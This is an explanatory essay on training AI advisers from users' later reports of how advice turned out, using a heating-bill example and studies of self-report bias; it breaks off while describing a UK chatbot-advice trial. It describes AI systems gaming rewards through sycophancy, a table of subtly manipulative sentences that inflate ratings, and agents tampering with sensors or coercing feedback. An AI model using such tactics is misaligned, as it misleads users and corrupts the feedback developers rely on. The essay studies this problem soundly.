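# When the person who took an AI's advice is the only source on how it turned out

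## The setting: advice, its result and the user's report

A language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT are language models that their developers have trained to answer questions, including requests for advice on how to sleep better, which exercises suit a bad knee, or how to learn Spanish in a year. Most other text, such as a translation, can be checked as soon as it is written, but the quality of advice shows later and outside the conversation. Advice about sleep, for example, turns out well or badly over the following weeks. The developer can't observe the result, so often the only way to learn it is to ask the person who took the advice.

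Developers have a reason to learn how advice turned out, because they improve models by scoring their outputs and training them to score higher. If the score for a piece of advice comes from the user's own account of the result, it matters what that account measures and whether the model's words can influence it.

The model gives an *answer*, which is all the text the user receives, including the advice and any caveats, predictions and encouragement. The user acts on some or all of the advice, and the *result* is what actually happens. Later she gives a *report* of how it went, either as a rating or in her own words. The developer converts the report into a number, the *reward*, and a training procedure adjusts the model so that the kinds of answer that earned high rewards become more frequent. The next person with a similar question gets an answer from the adjusted model.

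The AI's answer can influence the user's report in two ways. It affects what she does, and so the result. Because she has read it before she reports, it may also have changed her *interpretation*, the beliefs, expectations and standards she uses to turn a result into a report.

### Reward and training

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, using a numerical reward. Suppose a model answers a question in one of two ways, equally often at first, and the first way earns an average reward of 4 and the second an average of 3. A typical training procedure compares each answer's reward with the overall average, here 3.5, and slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model so that answers above the average become more probable and answers below it less probable. After enough rounds, the model mostly answers the first way. The procedure uses only the rewards, so this happens whether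 the first way scored higher because it gave better advice or merely because it pleased people more.

For chat assistants, the reward has usually come from people's opinions of answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions. Then they collect people's preferences between answers and train a second program, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, they have the first model produce answers, score those answers with the reward model, and use the scores to train it further with reinforcement learning.

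Developers use a reward model because training needs a great many scores and people are too slow to supply them. They commonly fit it with a formula called the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every answer a score and assumes that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. If one answer scores a point higher, the chance is about 73%, and with two points it is about 88%. Fitting means finding the scores that best account for the choices people made. The reinforcement learning that follows essentially makes preferred answers more probable and unfavored ones less probable, according to *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

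Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this method at OpenAI to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote model answers to some prompts and ranked the system's own answers to others; the rankings covered about 33,000 prompts. The contractors preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to that of the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many. Ouyang and colleagues specified that they had trained the model to match the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers. These people judged the answers by reading them, and their job did not include trying the advice and reporting back months later.

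User ratings also go into training. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* reports that an April 2025 update to ChatGPT added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. The update made the model sycophantic (given to flattery and agreement), and OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal may have contributed, together with several other changes. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A thumbs-up is typically an *immediate rating*, which the user gives at the end of the conversation, when she is the right person to ask about the result but can't yet know it.

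A system can wait longer before judging how an action went. *Synergy* (2026) describes an agent system (a model that carries out tasks with software tools as well as answering) in which a separate program reads the user's next several messages after each action and infers from them how well it went. The reason given for the delay is that real feedback is often indirect or deferred, and a consequence may appear only several turns later. The program also gives each inferred reward a confidence between 0 and 1, so that doubtful feedback has less effect. The reward changes the values attached to stored experiences, which the system retrieves when a similar task comes up, and leaves the model's own parameters unchanged. But the reward still comes from the source at issue here, what the user says afterwards, and it determines what the system does more of.

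### The case for rewarding consequences

*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, by the reinforcement learning pioneers Silver and Sutton (2025), gives the fullest argument for waiting for the result of advice instead of having people rate answers at once. The essay is a preprint of a chapter for the book *Designing an Intelligence*, which was still forthcoming in April 2026 according to Brown University's *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (2026).

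Silver and Sutton object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert judges a health assistant's advice or a scientific assistant's proposed experiment, or picks the best of several candidates, without seeing the results. They think this limits how good the model can get, because it can't discover a strategy that works better than the rater expects. If an unusual exercise program would help a patient more than the standard one, but the expert doesn't believe it, the model loses reward for suggesting the program and learns not to.

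Their favorite counterexamples come from areas where a machine can check the outcome. AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, found strategies that changed how people play. AlphaProof, a program for formal mathematics, started from around a hundred thousand formal proofs, many of them written by human mathematicians over years. It then generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proving system, which could check them without anyone's approval.

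They want the same for everyday assistance over long periods. They imagine a health assistant that tracks a user's sleep and activity for months through a wearable device and adjusts its recommendations to the trend. Some of the steps it recommends may bring no benefit in the short term, or even some cost, and prejudgement is badly suited to such advice. For these assistants they propose "grounded" rewards, meaning signals that arise from the environment itself. The reward might combine resting heart rate, sleep duration and activity levels for a health assistant, or be the learner's exam results for a language tutor.

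Silver and Sutton's examples so far are all measurements, but they add that grounded rewards may also come from humans, because humans are part of the assistant's environment. For example, a user could say whether she found a cake tasty, how tired she is after exercising, or how bad her headache is. An assistant could use these reports to improve its recipes, fitness suggestions or recommended medication. They expect this to lead to better assistance than having an expert judge the recipe or treatment in advance.

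The essay's comparison seems right, since someone who has eaten the cake knows something about it that a reader of the recipe doesn't. But the essay uses "grounded" for two different kinds of signal. A heart-rate sensor gives the same count for the same heart whether the assistant promised the user great progress or none. An exam depends on a person's judgement, but that person is the examiner, who has never talked to the tutor. The assistant learns of fatigue, however, from the user's own report. She has to decide how tired counts as very tired, and she may still remember the assistant saying that feeling worn out in the second week is a good sign. The essay's long list of possible rewards doesn't distinguish the two kinds and puts cost, error rates and energy consumption beside "likes" and "pleasure/pain".

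Other ways of sorting rewards don't isolate the user's report either. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward methods for language models, divides them by source into human and automated feedback. That would put a user's report of a headache in the same class as a contractor's ranking of two answers, and so lose the distinction Silver and Sutton care about, whether the consequences have happened yet. A user's report comes after the result, which gives it the advantage of a heart-rate reading, but it depends on a person's judgement, so it has at least some of the weakness of a contractor's ranking.

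Silver and Sutton acknowledge that a reward can be wrong, and suggest that users' satisfaction could help correct how it combines its signals. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes replied in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He treats measurements and reports alike, because he thinks a capable enough system would corrupt both. If the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, the system could take the user's tracker and attach it to a paint shaker. If the reward includes human feedback, the system could force people to give good feedback, or modify them until they do.

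Byrnes has in mind future agents that plan for years and act on the world directly. The distinction matters a good deal for a model that only gives advice. Such a model can't tamper with the tracker itself, though it could in principle persuade the user to misuse one. It ordinarily affects things only through the text it writes, and the person who reads that text will also write the report. The model can therefore influence the report without force, and without doing anything that would look like tampering to someone reading the conversation.

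### Ana's heating bill

Suppose a user, Ana, asks a model in October how to cut her heating bill. The model recommends three measures: turning the thermostat down at night, sealing the gap under the front door and shutting off the radiator in a spare room. Its answer also includes other information, perhaps how much people typically save or how soon she should expect to notice a difference. Ana does what it recommends, and the winter passes.

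In April the developer can get a reward in one of two ways. One is to ask Ana to rate the advice from 1 to 5. This is a *hindsight rating*, because she gives it after the result has occurred. The other is to read her gas meter, which doesn't involve her opinion.

A cold winter raises gas consumption whatever anyone advised, so the meter reading has to be corrected for the weather. One common correction uses degree days, which are the total, over every day of the winter, of how many degrees the outdoor temperature fell below a fixed level. Say that last winter Ana used 10,000 kilowatt-hours of gas over 2,000 degree days, or 5 per degree day. This winter was colder, with 2,200 degree days, and she used 9,900 kilowatt-hours, or 4.5 per degree day. Her house needed 10% less gas for the same amount of cold, and the reward from the meter reflects that. But at an unchanged price her bill fell by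 only 1%, and if Ana goes by the bill, she might well give the advice a 2.

A mild winter can have the opposite effect. If there are 1,800 degree days and Ana uses 9,000 kilowatt-hours, she is still using 5 kilowatt-hours per degree day, so the three measures had no effect that the meter can detect. But her bill is 10% lower, and Ana, who remembers taking some trouble over the front door, gives a 5.

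Errors of this sort do fairly little harm to training, because the weather doesn't depend on what the model wrote in October. Over thousands of users, good and bad luck will affect all kinds of answer alike, so no kind gains from it in the long run. The text around the advice is different because the model chooses it. Suppose two answers recommend the same three measures, and Ana would carry them out identically after either, but the answers differ in what else they tell her. A reward based on the gas meter would be the same for both answers, but one based on her rating might not be. The meter is therefore an *independent check*, meaning a measure of the result that, for a given result, comes out the same whatever the answer said.

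The meter is also incomplete, because it doesn't measure comfort. If Ana spent the winter in two sweaters and hated it, her gas consumption would still look excellent, and only she could tell the developer otherwise. Her rating, a single number from 1 to 5, may well reflect the cold evenings, the draft that finally stopped and what the answer led her to expect. The choice of reward therefore depends both on which signal is more accurate in Ana's case and on what a model learns from each one when it advises many thousands of people like her and is adjusted after every winter. It could learn how to cut heating bills, how to get good ratings from people who have heating bills, or some mixture of the two.

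## What goes into a report, and how an answer can change each part

Ana's April rating of the heating advice depends only partly on the size of her bill. It also depends on what she noticed over the winter, what she expected in October, what she thinks she would have paid without the three measures, whom she credits or blames for the result, and what she counts as success. The developer gets a rating only if she replies, and she may answer frankly or out of politeness.

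The answer she read in October can affect each of these six parts, often with a single sentence. It can also raise her rating by recommending something whose failure is hard to see. Every sentence that has these effects closely resembles an honest one.

| What changes | A sentence that could raise Ana's rating without saving her money | The honest sentence it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| What she notices | "Don't go by the bill, which rarely shows what you've saved. Go by how the house feels." | "Savings show only after you correct for the weather, so divide the gas you used by the winter's degree days." |
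| What she expected | "Measures like these hardly ever take anything off the first winter's bill." | "You may save very little if the spare room was already cold." |
| What she thinks would have happened otherwise | "If you did nothing, you'd probably pay a third more this winter." | "Your supplier has raised its price by 8%, so the same gas will cost you 8% more." |
| Whom she credits or blames | "This works if you keep to the schedule, so if you don't save anything, you'll know you let it slip." | "Turning the thermostat down saves gas only on the nights when you do it." |
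| What she counts as success | "Whatever the bill comes to, the real achievement is taking control of your energy use." | "If you care about comfort as well as money, judge the measures on both." |
| Whether she replies, and how frankly | "I put a lot of thought into this plan for you, so I'd love to hear how well it worked!" | "If someone asks you in April how it went, tell them if it didn't work." |
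| Which advice she gets | "Warm the house up more gradually, which will protect you from higher bills in years to come." | "Insulate the loft, which will cost you money this winter and save you some every winter after." |

### Noticing and expecting

People can see the same kind of result for years and miss what matters in it. In *Learning Through Noticing*, Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2014) studied seaweed farmers in Indonesia, who grow pieces of seaweed called pods on lines in the sea. Almost all of them had an opinion about the best distance between pods, but about 85% didn't know how big their own pods were and wouldn't guess what size was best. Trials on the farmers' own plots suggested that their spacing was close to the best and their pod size was far from it. Taking part in the trials did little to change their pod size. They changed their methods only after the researchers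 gave them a summary of the yields from their own plots by pod size.

The summary helped the farmers because it directed their attention to something that mattered. An answer can just as easily direct attention to whatever will look good or bad later. *The Nocebo Effect*, a review of research on the harm that comes from expecting harm, describes an early study of lumbar punctures. Of 15 patients who were told to expect a headache afterwards, seven had one. None of the 13 patients who got no warning did. The groups were small, and we can't tell from these results whether the warning caused headaches or made patients notice and mention headaches they would have had anyway. *Nocebo effects in long-term health conditions*, a systematic review from 2026, suggests the second explanation. In five studies of side effects, the nocebo effect appeared mainly as patients reporting more symptoms or attributing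 them to the treatment, rather than as physical deterioration caused by the experiment.

Expectation can also change how a person judges what she has noticed. The standard theory comes from research on customer satisfaction. Oliver (1980), in *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions*, proposed that satisfaction depends on what a person expected and on disconfirmation, which is the gap between what she expected and what she thinks she got. One can write a simple version as a sum:

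satisfaction = a × expectation + b × (perceived performance − expectation)

Here *a* is the direct effect of the expectation, since someone who expects a good result may be inclined to judge it good, and *b* is the pleasure of getting a better result than expected. If Ana's expectation goes up by one point and nothing else changes, her satisfaction changes by *a* − *b*. So a low forecast raises her rating only if *b* is larger than *a*, and a high forecast raises it only if *a* is larger. Tse and Wilton (1988), in *Models of Consumer Satisfaction Formation*, found in a laboratory experiment that perceived performance also affects satisfaction directly. That would add a third term but wouldn't change the effect of a forecast.

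Oliver tested the model in a two-stage field study of flu inoculation, and the results supported it both for people who were inoculated and for people who weren't. In *The Expectancy-Disconfirmation Model and Citizen Satisfaction with Public Services*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues say it has since become the predominant explanation of how satisfied citizens are with public services. But a field study works with the expectations people already have, and people who expect a lot may differ from others in many ways. An experiment is needed to find out what happens when someone else sets a person's expectation, which is the question in Ana's case.

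The experiments have been less favorable. In *Reconsidering the expectancy disconfirmation model. Three experimental replications*, Grimmelikhuijsen and Porumbescu (2017) revisited an experiment by Van Ryzin that varied what people expected of a public service and how well it performed. On their reading, Van Ryzin found that performance affected satisfaction and disconfirmation didn't. They repeated the experiment closely, then with more extreme differences, and got the same result both times. In a third experiment, they gave participants the expectation after the performance. This time expectation did matter, but in the opposite direction to the one a low forecast relies on. In a conference abstract, *Revisiting the expectancy disconfirmation model*, they report that among people who learned of the same high performance, those who then read a low expectation gave much lower ratings than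 those who read a high one. They think the expectation worked as an anchor, a value that pulls later judgements toward itself.

Researchers interpret this record differently. In *A replication of "an experimental test of the expectancy-disconfirmation theory of citizen satisfaction"*, Chen and colleagues (2022) repeated Van Ryzin's experiment in Chinese cities, including Hong Kong. FORRT's *An Experimental Test of the Expectancy-Disconfirmation Theory of Citizen Satisfaction*, an entry in a database of replications, lists the attempt as successful. But Chen and colleagues describe the earlier experiments as supporting the model, so part of the disagreement is over what Van Ryzin found.

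A gloomy forecast in October may therefore do nothing for Ana's rating. If she remembers it only when she fills in the form in April, it may even lower her rating, and a forecast like "people who do this are usually delighted by spring" would raise it. Training would make whichever forecast had gone with higher ratings more frequent, even if the developer didn't know which one that was or why. It would be reassuring if forecasts had no effect on ratings, as the first two replications suggest, because training would then have nothing to learn from them.

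### What would have happened, who is to blame, and what counts

Forecasts are also risky for a model whose reward is Ana's rating. If the forecast is too gloomy, she may not bother with the measures, and if it's too bright, the bill may show it was wrong. An estimate of what she would have paid without the advice has neither problem, because she never observes the *comparison case*, meaning what would have happened had she not followed the advice. Oliver's flu study had the same difficulty, since someone who stays healthy all winter can't tell whether the inoculation was the reason. Oliver's later textbook on satisfaction adds regret to the list of causes and describes it as "what might have been", so an imagined alternative can affect satisfaction as well as a remembered forecast. An inflated estimate makes the measures more attractive in October and the bill look better in April. Ana could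 get some idea of the true figure by correcting for the weather, but she'd have to know how.

The warning about the schedule affects what Ana blames for a high bill. Few people turn down a thermostat every night from October to April. If the bill is low, Ana can credit the advice, and if it's high, she'll blame the week in January when she forgot, not the advice. People do assign causes on weak evidence. *Nocebo effects in long-term health conditions* describes an experiment in which about a quarter of the participants blamed symptoms on a medication that didn't exist, and their beliefs about medicines helped to predict who would. The honest sentence about the thermostat also makes savings depend on what Ana does, but she can still conclude that the advice was bad. If she turned the thermostat down on most nights and saved nothing, she knows that something other than her discipline was at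 fault.

Ana's standard for success is also partly open. TheorizeIt's online catalog entry *Expectation confirmation theory* explains that expectation can't be the only standard, because someone who expected bad service and got it is unlikely to be satisfied. Researchers have therefore proposed that people also compare a result with their desires, their ideals, what seems fair, or past experience. *The dimensional stability of the standards used in the disconfirmation paradigm* (2005) adds goals and norms, and refers to the standards "brought to mind at the time of judgment". If Ana uses whichever standard comes to mind, an answer can help to supply it. She asked about her bill, but by April she may be judging the result by how much in control she feels.

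### Replies, and advice that can't visibly fail

The developer averages the ratings of the people who reply. If a model's answer leaves disappointed users feeling that a low rating would be ungrateful, some could decide not to reply and others could give a higher rating than they otherwise would. The average would then rise without anyone thinking better of the result. There is little direct evidence of this effect. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) worry that asking people whether an AI system changed their behavior could itself incline them to say yes, because of acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with whatever a question suggests. Their concern is more about the wording of the developer's question than the wording of the model's answer, but it suggests that replies of this kind are easily influenced.

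The remaining route changes the advice rather than Ana's interpretation, so that whatever happens will be hard to recognize as failure. If she is told that warming the house gradually will protect her from higher bills in five years' time, neither her bill nor her gas meter can show in April that the advice failed. Researchers know little about how people rate things that are hard to evaluate. An Encyclopedia.pub entry that uses mobile phones as its example describes one such question as under-researched, namely whether a missed expectation affects satisfaction differently when the feature is hard to evaluate. This route creates a problem for anyone who wants models to think further ahead. Silver and Sutton argued for rewarding consequences partly because some good steps, such as loft insulation, bring no benefit at first. To someone reading an April rating, advice to insulate the loft looks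 much like the advice about gradual warming.

### Informing and shaping

To separate the honest sentences from the others, it works better to ask whether a passage makes Ana's report a better or worse guide to the result than to look at the wording alone. Both sentences about what she should notice tell her, correctly, that the bill is a poor guide. *Shaping the interpretation* means changing her interpretation in a way that makes her report a worse guide to the result. If the change makes her report a better guide, the passage has informed her.

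A test of this criterion would compare two groups of users who got the same advice and had the same mix of results, where only one group's answer contained the passage. Without the warning about correcting for the weather, Ana may give the advice a 2 if she cut her gas use in a cold winter, and a 5 if she saved nothing in a mild one. With the warning, the 2 should go up and the 5 should come down. The low forecast would raise both ratings, if it works as Oliver's model allows. Raising both is a warning sign but not proof, because sometimes everyone has the same reason to rate too low. If the price of gas has gone up for all the users, a passage that mentions this could raise every rating and still make the ratings more accurate.

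Training compares answers, so reports also have to be reliable for comparing different answers, not only for comparing people who read the same one. Suppose a sentence in an answer raises every reader's rating by exactly one point. Those readers' ratings stay in the same order, so a developer can compare them with each other as well as before. But in training, the answer would be rated above an equally good one without the sentence.

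A true but selective statement is a harder test. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who doesn't want you to board a plane and misleads you by telling you about real, recent plane crashes. Suppose Ana's answer says "A cold winter can hide your savings" but leaves out that a mild winter can produce savings that the measures didn't cause. The sentence will help users read their bills more accurately after a cold winter, but not after a mild one. So the reports, taken one at a time, are better guides than they would be with no warning.

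Their average, however, is a worse guide. With no warning, people rate the advice too low after cold winters and too high after mild ones, and over enough winters these errors roughly cancel. The half-warning removes only the errors that pulled the average down. Since training works on averages, the half-warning leads to a higher reward for the same results. For the developer's purposes it counts as shaping, even though a fact-checker would find no errors in the answer.

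Encouragement in an answer can improve users' results and can also lead them to rate the same results more highly. Suppose the answer includes "Most people find the cooler bedroom hard for a week and then stop minding". If this keeps Ana turning the thermostat down through January, she uses less gas, and she's right to give a higher rating. In medicine, such an effect can be strikingly direct. *The Nocebo Effect* describes asthma patients whose airways widened after they took a drug that normally narrows them, when researchers had presented it as one that widens them. To find out whether encouragement also affects how users interpret their results, a developer has to compare users who saved the same amount and see whether those who read the encouraging sentence give higher ratings. Some of them probably would, since people tend to like being encouraged. Only part of the rise in the average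 rating would then be earned by better results. A developer could estimate the earned and unearned parts with meter readings from a sample of users. Without those readings, the developer couldn't separate the two, and an unearned rise in ratings would increase the model's reward as much as an earned rise of the same size.

To choose a criterion for judging advice, a person has to know what the advice was supposed to achieve. The sentence inviting Ana to judge comfort as well as money makes her report less reliable as evidence about her gas bill. But we may learn more from it about whether the advice was good for her, which a meter can't measure.

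### Manipulation without intent

All of this can happen without the model having a high rating as a goal. Whether it then counts as manipulation depends on the definition. Carroll and colleagues sort definitions by four properties: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

Incentive is the easiest to establish. In their sense, it exists when a behavior would increase the reward a system gets in training. They recommend drawing a diagram of causes and looking for a path from the system's action, through the thing it might influence, to its reward. Ana's case has such a path, because the answer can affect her interpretation, which affects her report and so the reward. But the path shows only that this kind of influence could increase the reward. The model may never learn to use it, for lack of data or training time, and there's little to learn if its words hardly affect people.

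Intent is harder to establish. Carroll and colleagues ascribe it to a system if the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how a behavior affects some objective. A model that learned to write low forecasts because they got higher ratings needn't be doing either. One test they discuss is whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. If low forecasts stopped raising ratings, further training would get rid of them, but without it the finished model might well keep writing them. In that case, only the training procedure adapts to the effects of low forecasts, and the model keeps doing what it learned in earlier training.

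Researchers don't agree on how to measure intent, which is a reason to leave it out of the definition of manipulation. Carroll and colleagues also see a reason to keep it. A system that is trying out behaviors at random might once do something covert and harmful, and it seems wrong to call that accident manipulation. A trained habit falls between an accident and a plan, because nobody planned it but it recurs across conversations. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition that covers such habits. It applies the term "dark patterns", originally used for website designs that trick people into choices, to language models. It defines a dark pattern as a manipulative or deceptive strategy that steers users toward beliefs or actions they might not otherwise adopt, whether or not anyone intended it.

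Carroll and colleagues define covertness as how far a person is unaware of the way a system is trying to change her. Ana can reread the October answer, but she can't see that it contains a low forecast because such forecasts had earned higher ratings. Carroll and colleagues leave open whether ignorance of the training process is enough to make the influence covert. Rereading may not help her much anyway. Shi and colleagues showed 34 participants pairs of replies to eleven scenarios, with a dark pattern in one reply of each pair. The participants readily picked out commercial bias and overconfidence, but they often missed flattery and politeness or took them for ordinary chatbot manners. The sentences that could raise Ana's rating are closer to those manners than to commercial bias or overconfidence.

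Under one proposal that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. The low forecast may well do Ana no harm by this standard, since she pays the same bill and feels better about it. But it harms later users, who get their advice from a model that learned to write pleasing forecasts instead of learning to cut heating bills. A definition that considers only the person in the conversation leaves out the harm to these users.

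So a model with this habit isn't manipulating Ana if manipulation requires a plan, but it may well be under Shi and colleagues' definition. A narrower term, feedback tampering, describes a system that gets the user to give feedback that raises the system's reward without making her better off. Whichever term applies, the developer's problem is that the ratings no longer show which advice worked.

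### How evaluations measure manipulation

Current evaluations mostly avoid the question of intent by measuring what the model writes and what people do afterwards. One of the largest, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. It defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, and then either talked with the model or read a set of cards. The model had a hidden goal of persuading them to take one side. For some participants, the researchers also told it to use manipulative techniques, while for others they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive.

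The researchers then counted eight kinds of manipulative cue, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency. They used another language model to find these cues in the conversations about policy. At least one appeared in 30.3% of the model's responses when they told it to manipulate and in 8.8% when they didn't. They measured the effect on people separately, by how their opinions moved and whether they would act on them, for instance by giving up part of a bonus. In the policy conversations, the model influenced people more than the cards did on most of these measures, but the instructions to manipulate made no significant difference. Appeals to fear and guilt were even associated with less change in belief.

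A count of cues would miss most of what an answer could do to Ana's rating. It might record the warning about the schedule as an appeal to guilt, but it would miss a low forecast, which is the opposite of a false promise. Measuring beliefs comes closer to capturing these effects, but Akbulut and colleagues recorded beliefs and choices in the same session as the conversation, and the funds and supplements were fictitious, so participants had no results to look back on. To detect shaping, an evaluation would have to give people the same advice with different text around it, wait, and compare the reports of people who had the same results. Grimmelikhuijsen and Porumbescu's third experiment had part of that design. It varied both performance and expectation, so among people who learned of high performance, it could compare those who then read a high expectation with those who read a low one.

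## How far people's reports depart from measured results

Most studies of advice and treatment rely on what people say afterwards. A few also include a physical measurement, official records or a comparison group, so researchers can see how inaccurate the reports are and sometimes which part is wrong.

### Relief and lung function

Asthma suits this comparison because a patient can say how much better she feels and then blow into a machine that measures her breathing. Wechsler, Kelley and colleagues (2011), in *Active Albuterol or Placebo, Sham Acupuncture, or No Intervention in Asthma*, compared an inhaler of albuterol, a drug that opens the airways, with a drug-free inhaler, fake acupuncture, and waiting. They chose 46 patients whose lungs had responded to albuterol in an earlier test, and 39 finished the study. Each patient received each intervention three times over twelve visits, in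 random order.

At every visit, the researchers measured the patient's FEV1, the volume of air a person can force out in one second, every 20 minutes for two hours. The patient also rated her improvement from 0 (none) to 10 (complete), and the researchers converted this rating to a percentage.

| Intervention | Average rise in FEV1 | How often FEV1 rose by at least 12% | Average improvement patients reported |
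|---|---|---|---|
| Albuterol inhaler | 20.1% | 77% | 50% |
| Placebo inhaler | 7.5% | 24% | 45% |
| Fake acupuncture | 7.3% | 20% | 46% |
| No intervention | 7.1% | 18% | 21% |

Albuterol improved lung function nearly three times as much as the placebos did, but patients' ratings were only slightly higher, at 50% versus 45%. That difference wasn't statistically significant, though a larger study might have found a small real one. The two placebos raised ratings by about 25 points over waiting but had no detectable effect on the lungs. Someone who had only the ratings could learn that patients prefer treatment to waiting, but very little about which treatment opens the airways.

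The same patients gave all the ratings, so differences between patients can't explain this. Wechsler and colleagues suggest that the patients' expectations raised their ratings. They consider it less likely that patients wanted to please the researchers, because patients reported some improvement even after no treatment, when a wish to please should have led them to report none. But this reasoning depends on a guess about what the patients thought the researchers hoped to hear. The rating scale was also new and could not record that someone felt worse.

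Wechsler and colleagues also describe a trial that gave 610 asthma patients either a placebo or the asthma drug montelukast, and presented the treatment to some of them in optimistic terms. The optimistic wording raised the ratings given by patients on the placebo without changing their objective measurements. For patients on montelukast, it changed neither. This resembles the case of two answers that give Ana the same heating advice with different text around it. One trial can't establish that the pattern holds more widely, but if it does, optimistic wording raises the ratings of useless advice more than those of good advice, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

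In some older experiments, strong suggestion seemed to open the airways themselves. Wechsler and colleagues point out that most of these experiments had no untreated group, and that the two that did found no placebo effect. Lung function varies over a couple of hours anyway, as the 7.1% rise after no treatment shows, so without an untreated group it's easy to mistake that change for an effect of suggestion.

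A person's rating can be right even when it disagrees with a measurement. *Is nebulized saline a placebo in COPD?* describes a trial in which 34 people with a chronic lung disease inhaled a mist of salt water from one of two kinds of nebulizer and rated their breathlessness from 1 (none) to 7 (the worst possible). The average rating improved from 3.9 to 3.0 with one nebulizer, but only from 3.5 to 3.3 with the other, which served as the placebo. FEV1, the amount of air a person can force out in one second, didn't improve with either. If the patients couldn't tell the nebulizers apart, expectation should have affected both groups about equally, so the first group may have felt a real benefit that FEV1 doesn't measure. Other independent checks can also miss part of a result. Ana's gas meter, for example, doesn't show whether a bedroom is cold.

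### Remembering the starting point

The asthma patients judged a change over two hours. A person who reports on months of following advice also has to remember how things were before. She may compare her results with that memory instead of with what would have happened without the advice, which she can't observe.

In *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had*, Conway and Ross (1984) asked students to rate their study skills, then gave some of them a study-skills course and left the others on a waiting list. Later they asked everyone to recall their original ratings. Students who had taken the course recalled lower ratings than they had given, while those on the waiting list showed no such bias. The course had no effect on grades, but the students who took it believed they had improved.

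*A comparison of conventional and retrospective measures of change in symptoms* found an error in the same direction among patients who had surgery to repair a hernia or remove their gallbladder. The researchers calculated a larger improvement when they used patients' memories of their earlier symptoms than when they used the ratings patients had given before surgery.

Relying on memory can also make a treatment look less effective. In *Quality Assessment and Modulating Factors on Self-Regulatory Behavior in Peer-Assisted Medical Learning*, 335 people on medical courses rated their competence in 35 areas before and after the course. Afterwards, they also rated how competent they thought they had been at the start. The two ratings of their starting competence differed significantly in 23 areas. In 22 of those, participants remembered being more competent than they had first reported, which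 would have made their improvement look smaller.

The paper interprets the gap as participants rating themselves too low at first and correcting this later. That's plausible, since it's difficult to rate your skill at a procedure before you've learned what good performance involves. However, a gap between two self-ratings can't show which one is wrong. The study-skills experiment is stronger evidence because it also had grades.

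People can also fail to report a real improvement. *Helpers' Self-Assessment Biases Before and after Helping Skills Training* tested a program that taught novices how to help someone talk through a problem. Their skills improved on objective measures, but the ratings given by the helpers and by the people they helped did not. Before the training, helpers mostly rated their sessions about as highly as the people they were helping did. Afterwards, they rated the quality of the session and the relationship lower than those people did. Perhaps the training also raised their standard for a good session. Anyone who judged the course by the helpers' ratings would have wrongly concluded that it taught them nothing.

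### Results that people can't compare

The longest comparison of this kind began in the 1930s with a program to keep boys in Massachusetts out of trouble. Northeastern University's *Cambridge Somerville Youth Study* explains that schools, churches, welfare agencies and the police recommended boys aged 5 to 13, some of whom they considered difficult and some average. The researchers paired similar boys and tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair would get help, including counseling. The program ended in 1945.

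McCord (1978), in *A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects*, traced the participants in middle age and compared 253 men from the program with the 253 men paired with them, using personal contacts and records from courts, mental hospitals and alcohol treatment centers. The men who had received help tended to speak of the program as if it had been good for them. But the comparison suggested that it had done harm, as measured by criminal behavior, death, disease, occupational status and job satisfaction. According to Northeastern University, the treated men were significantly more likely to have committed two or more crimes and to have died before age 35.

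We should be somewhat cautious about the finding of harm. Follow-ups in 1948 and 1956 had found no effect on offending in either direction, and McCord compared the two groups on many outcomes, which makes it more likely that some differences arose by chance. But even if the program had no effect on the outcomes in the records, the men's accounts were still more favorable than the records. The men may have been right that their counselors were kind to them, but they couldn't know how their lives would have gone if the coin toss had put them in the control group.

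People can misjudge how long their work would have taken without AI, even when the work is recent. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in which 16 programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI tools. The programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. The measured times showed that AI had made them 19% slower.

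The programmers' estimate after doing the work was much closer to their forecast than to the measurement, so the experience seems to have taught them little about the tools' effect. Each programmer knew roughly how long a task had taken with AI, but not how long it would have taken without AI. The trial is evidence about self-assessment, and its 19% slowdown doesn't describe current tools. In a February 2026 update, METR said AI was probably speeding programmers up more than it had a year earlier. It also warned that its newer data were unreliable, partly because many programmers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

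### Following a chatbot's advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial to follow up with people after a chatbot gave them advice. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran the trial with a representative sample of 2,302 people in Britain. Most spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship problem with OpenAI's GPT-4o, while a control group spent the same time talking with it about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants answered questions about what they had done and how they felt.

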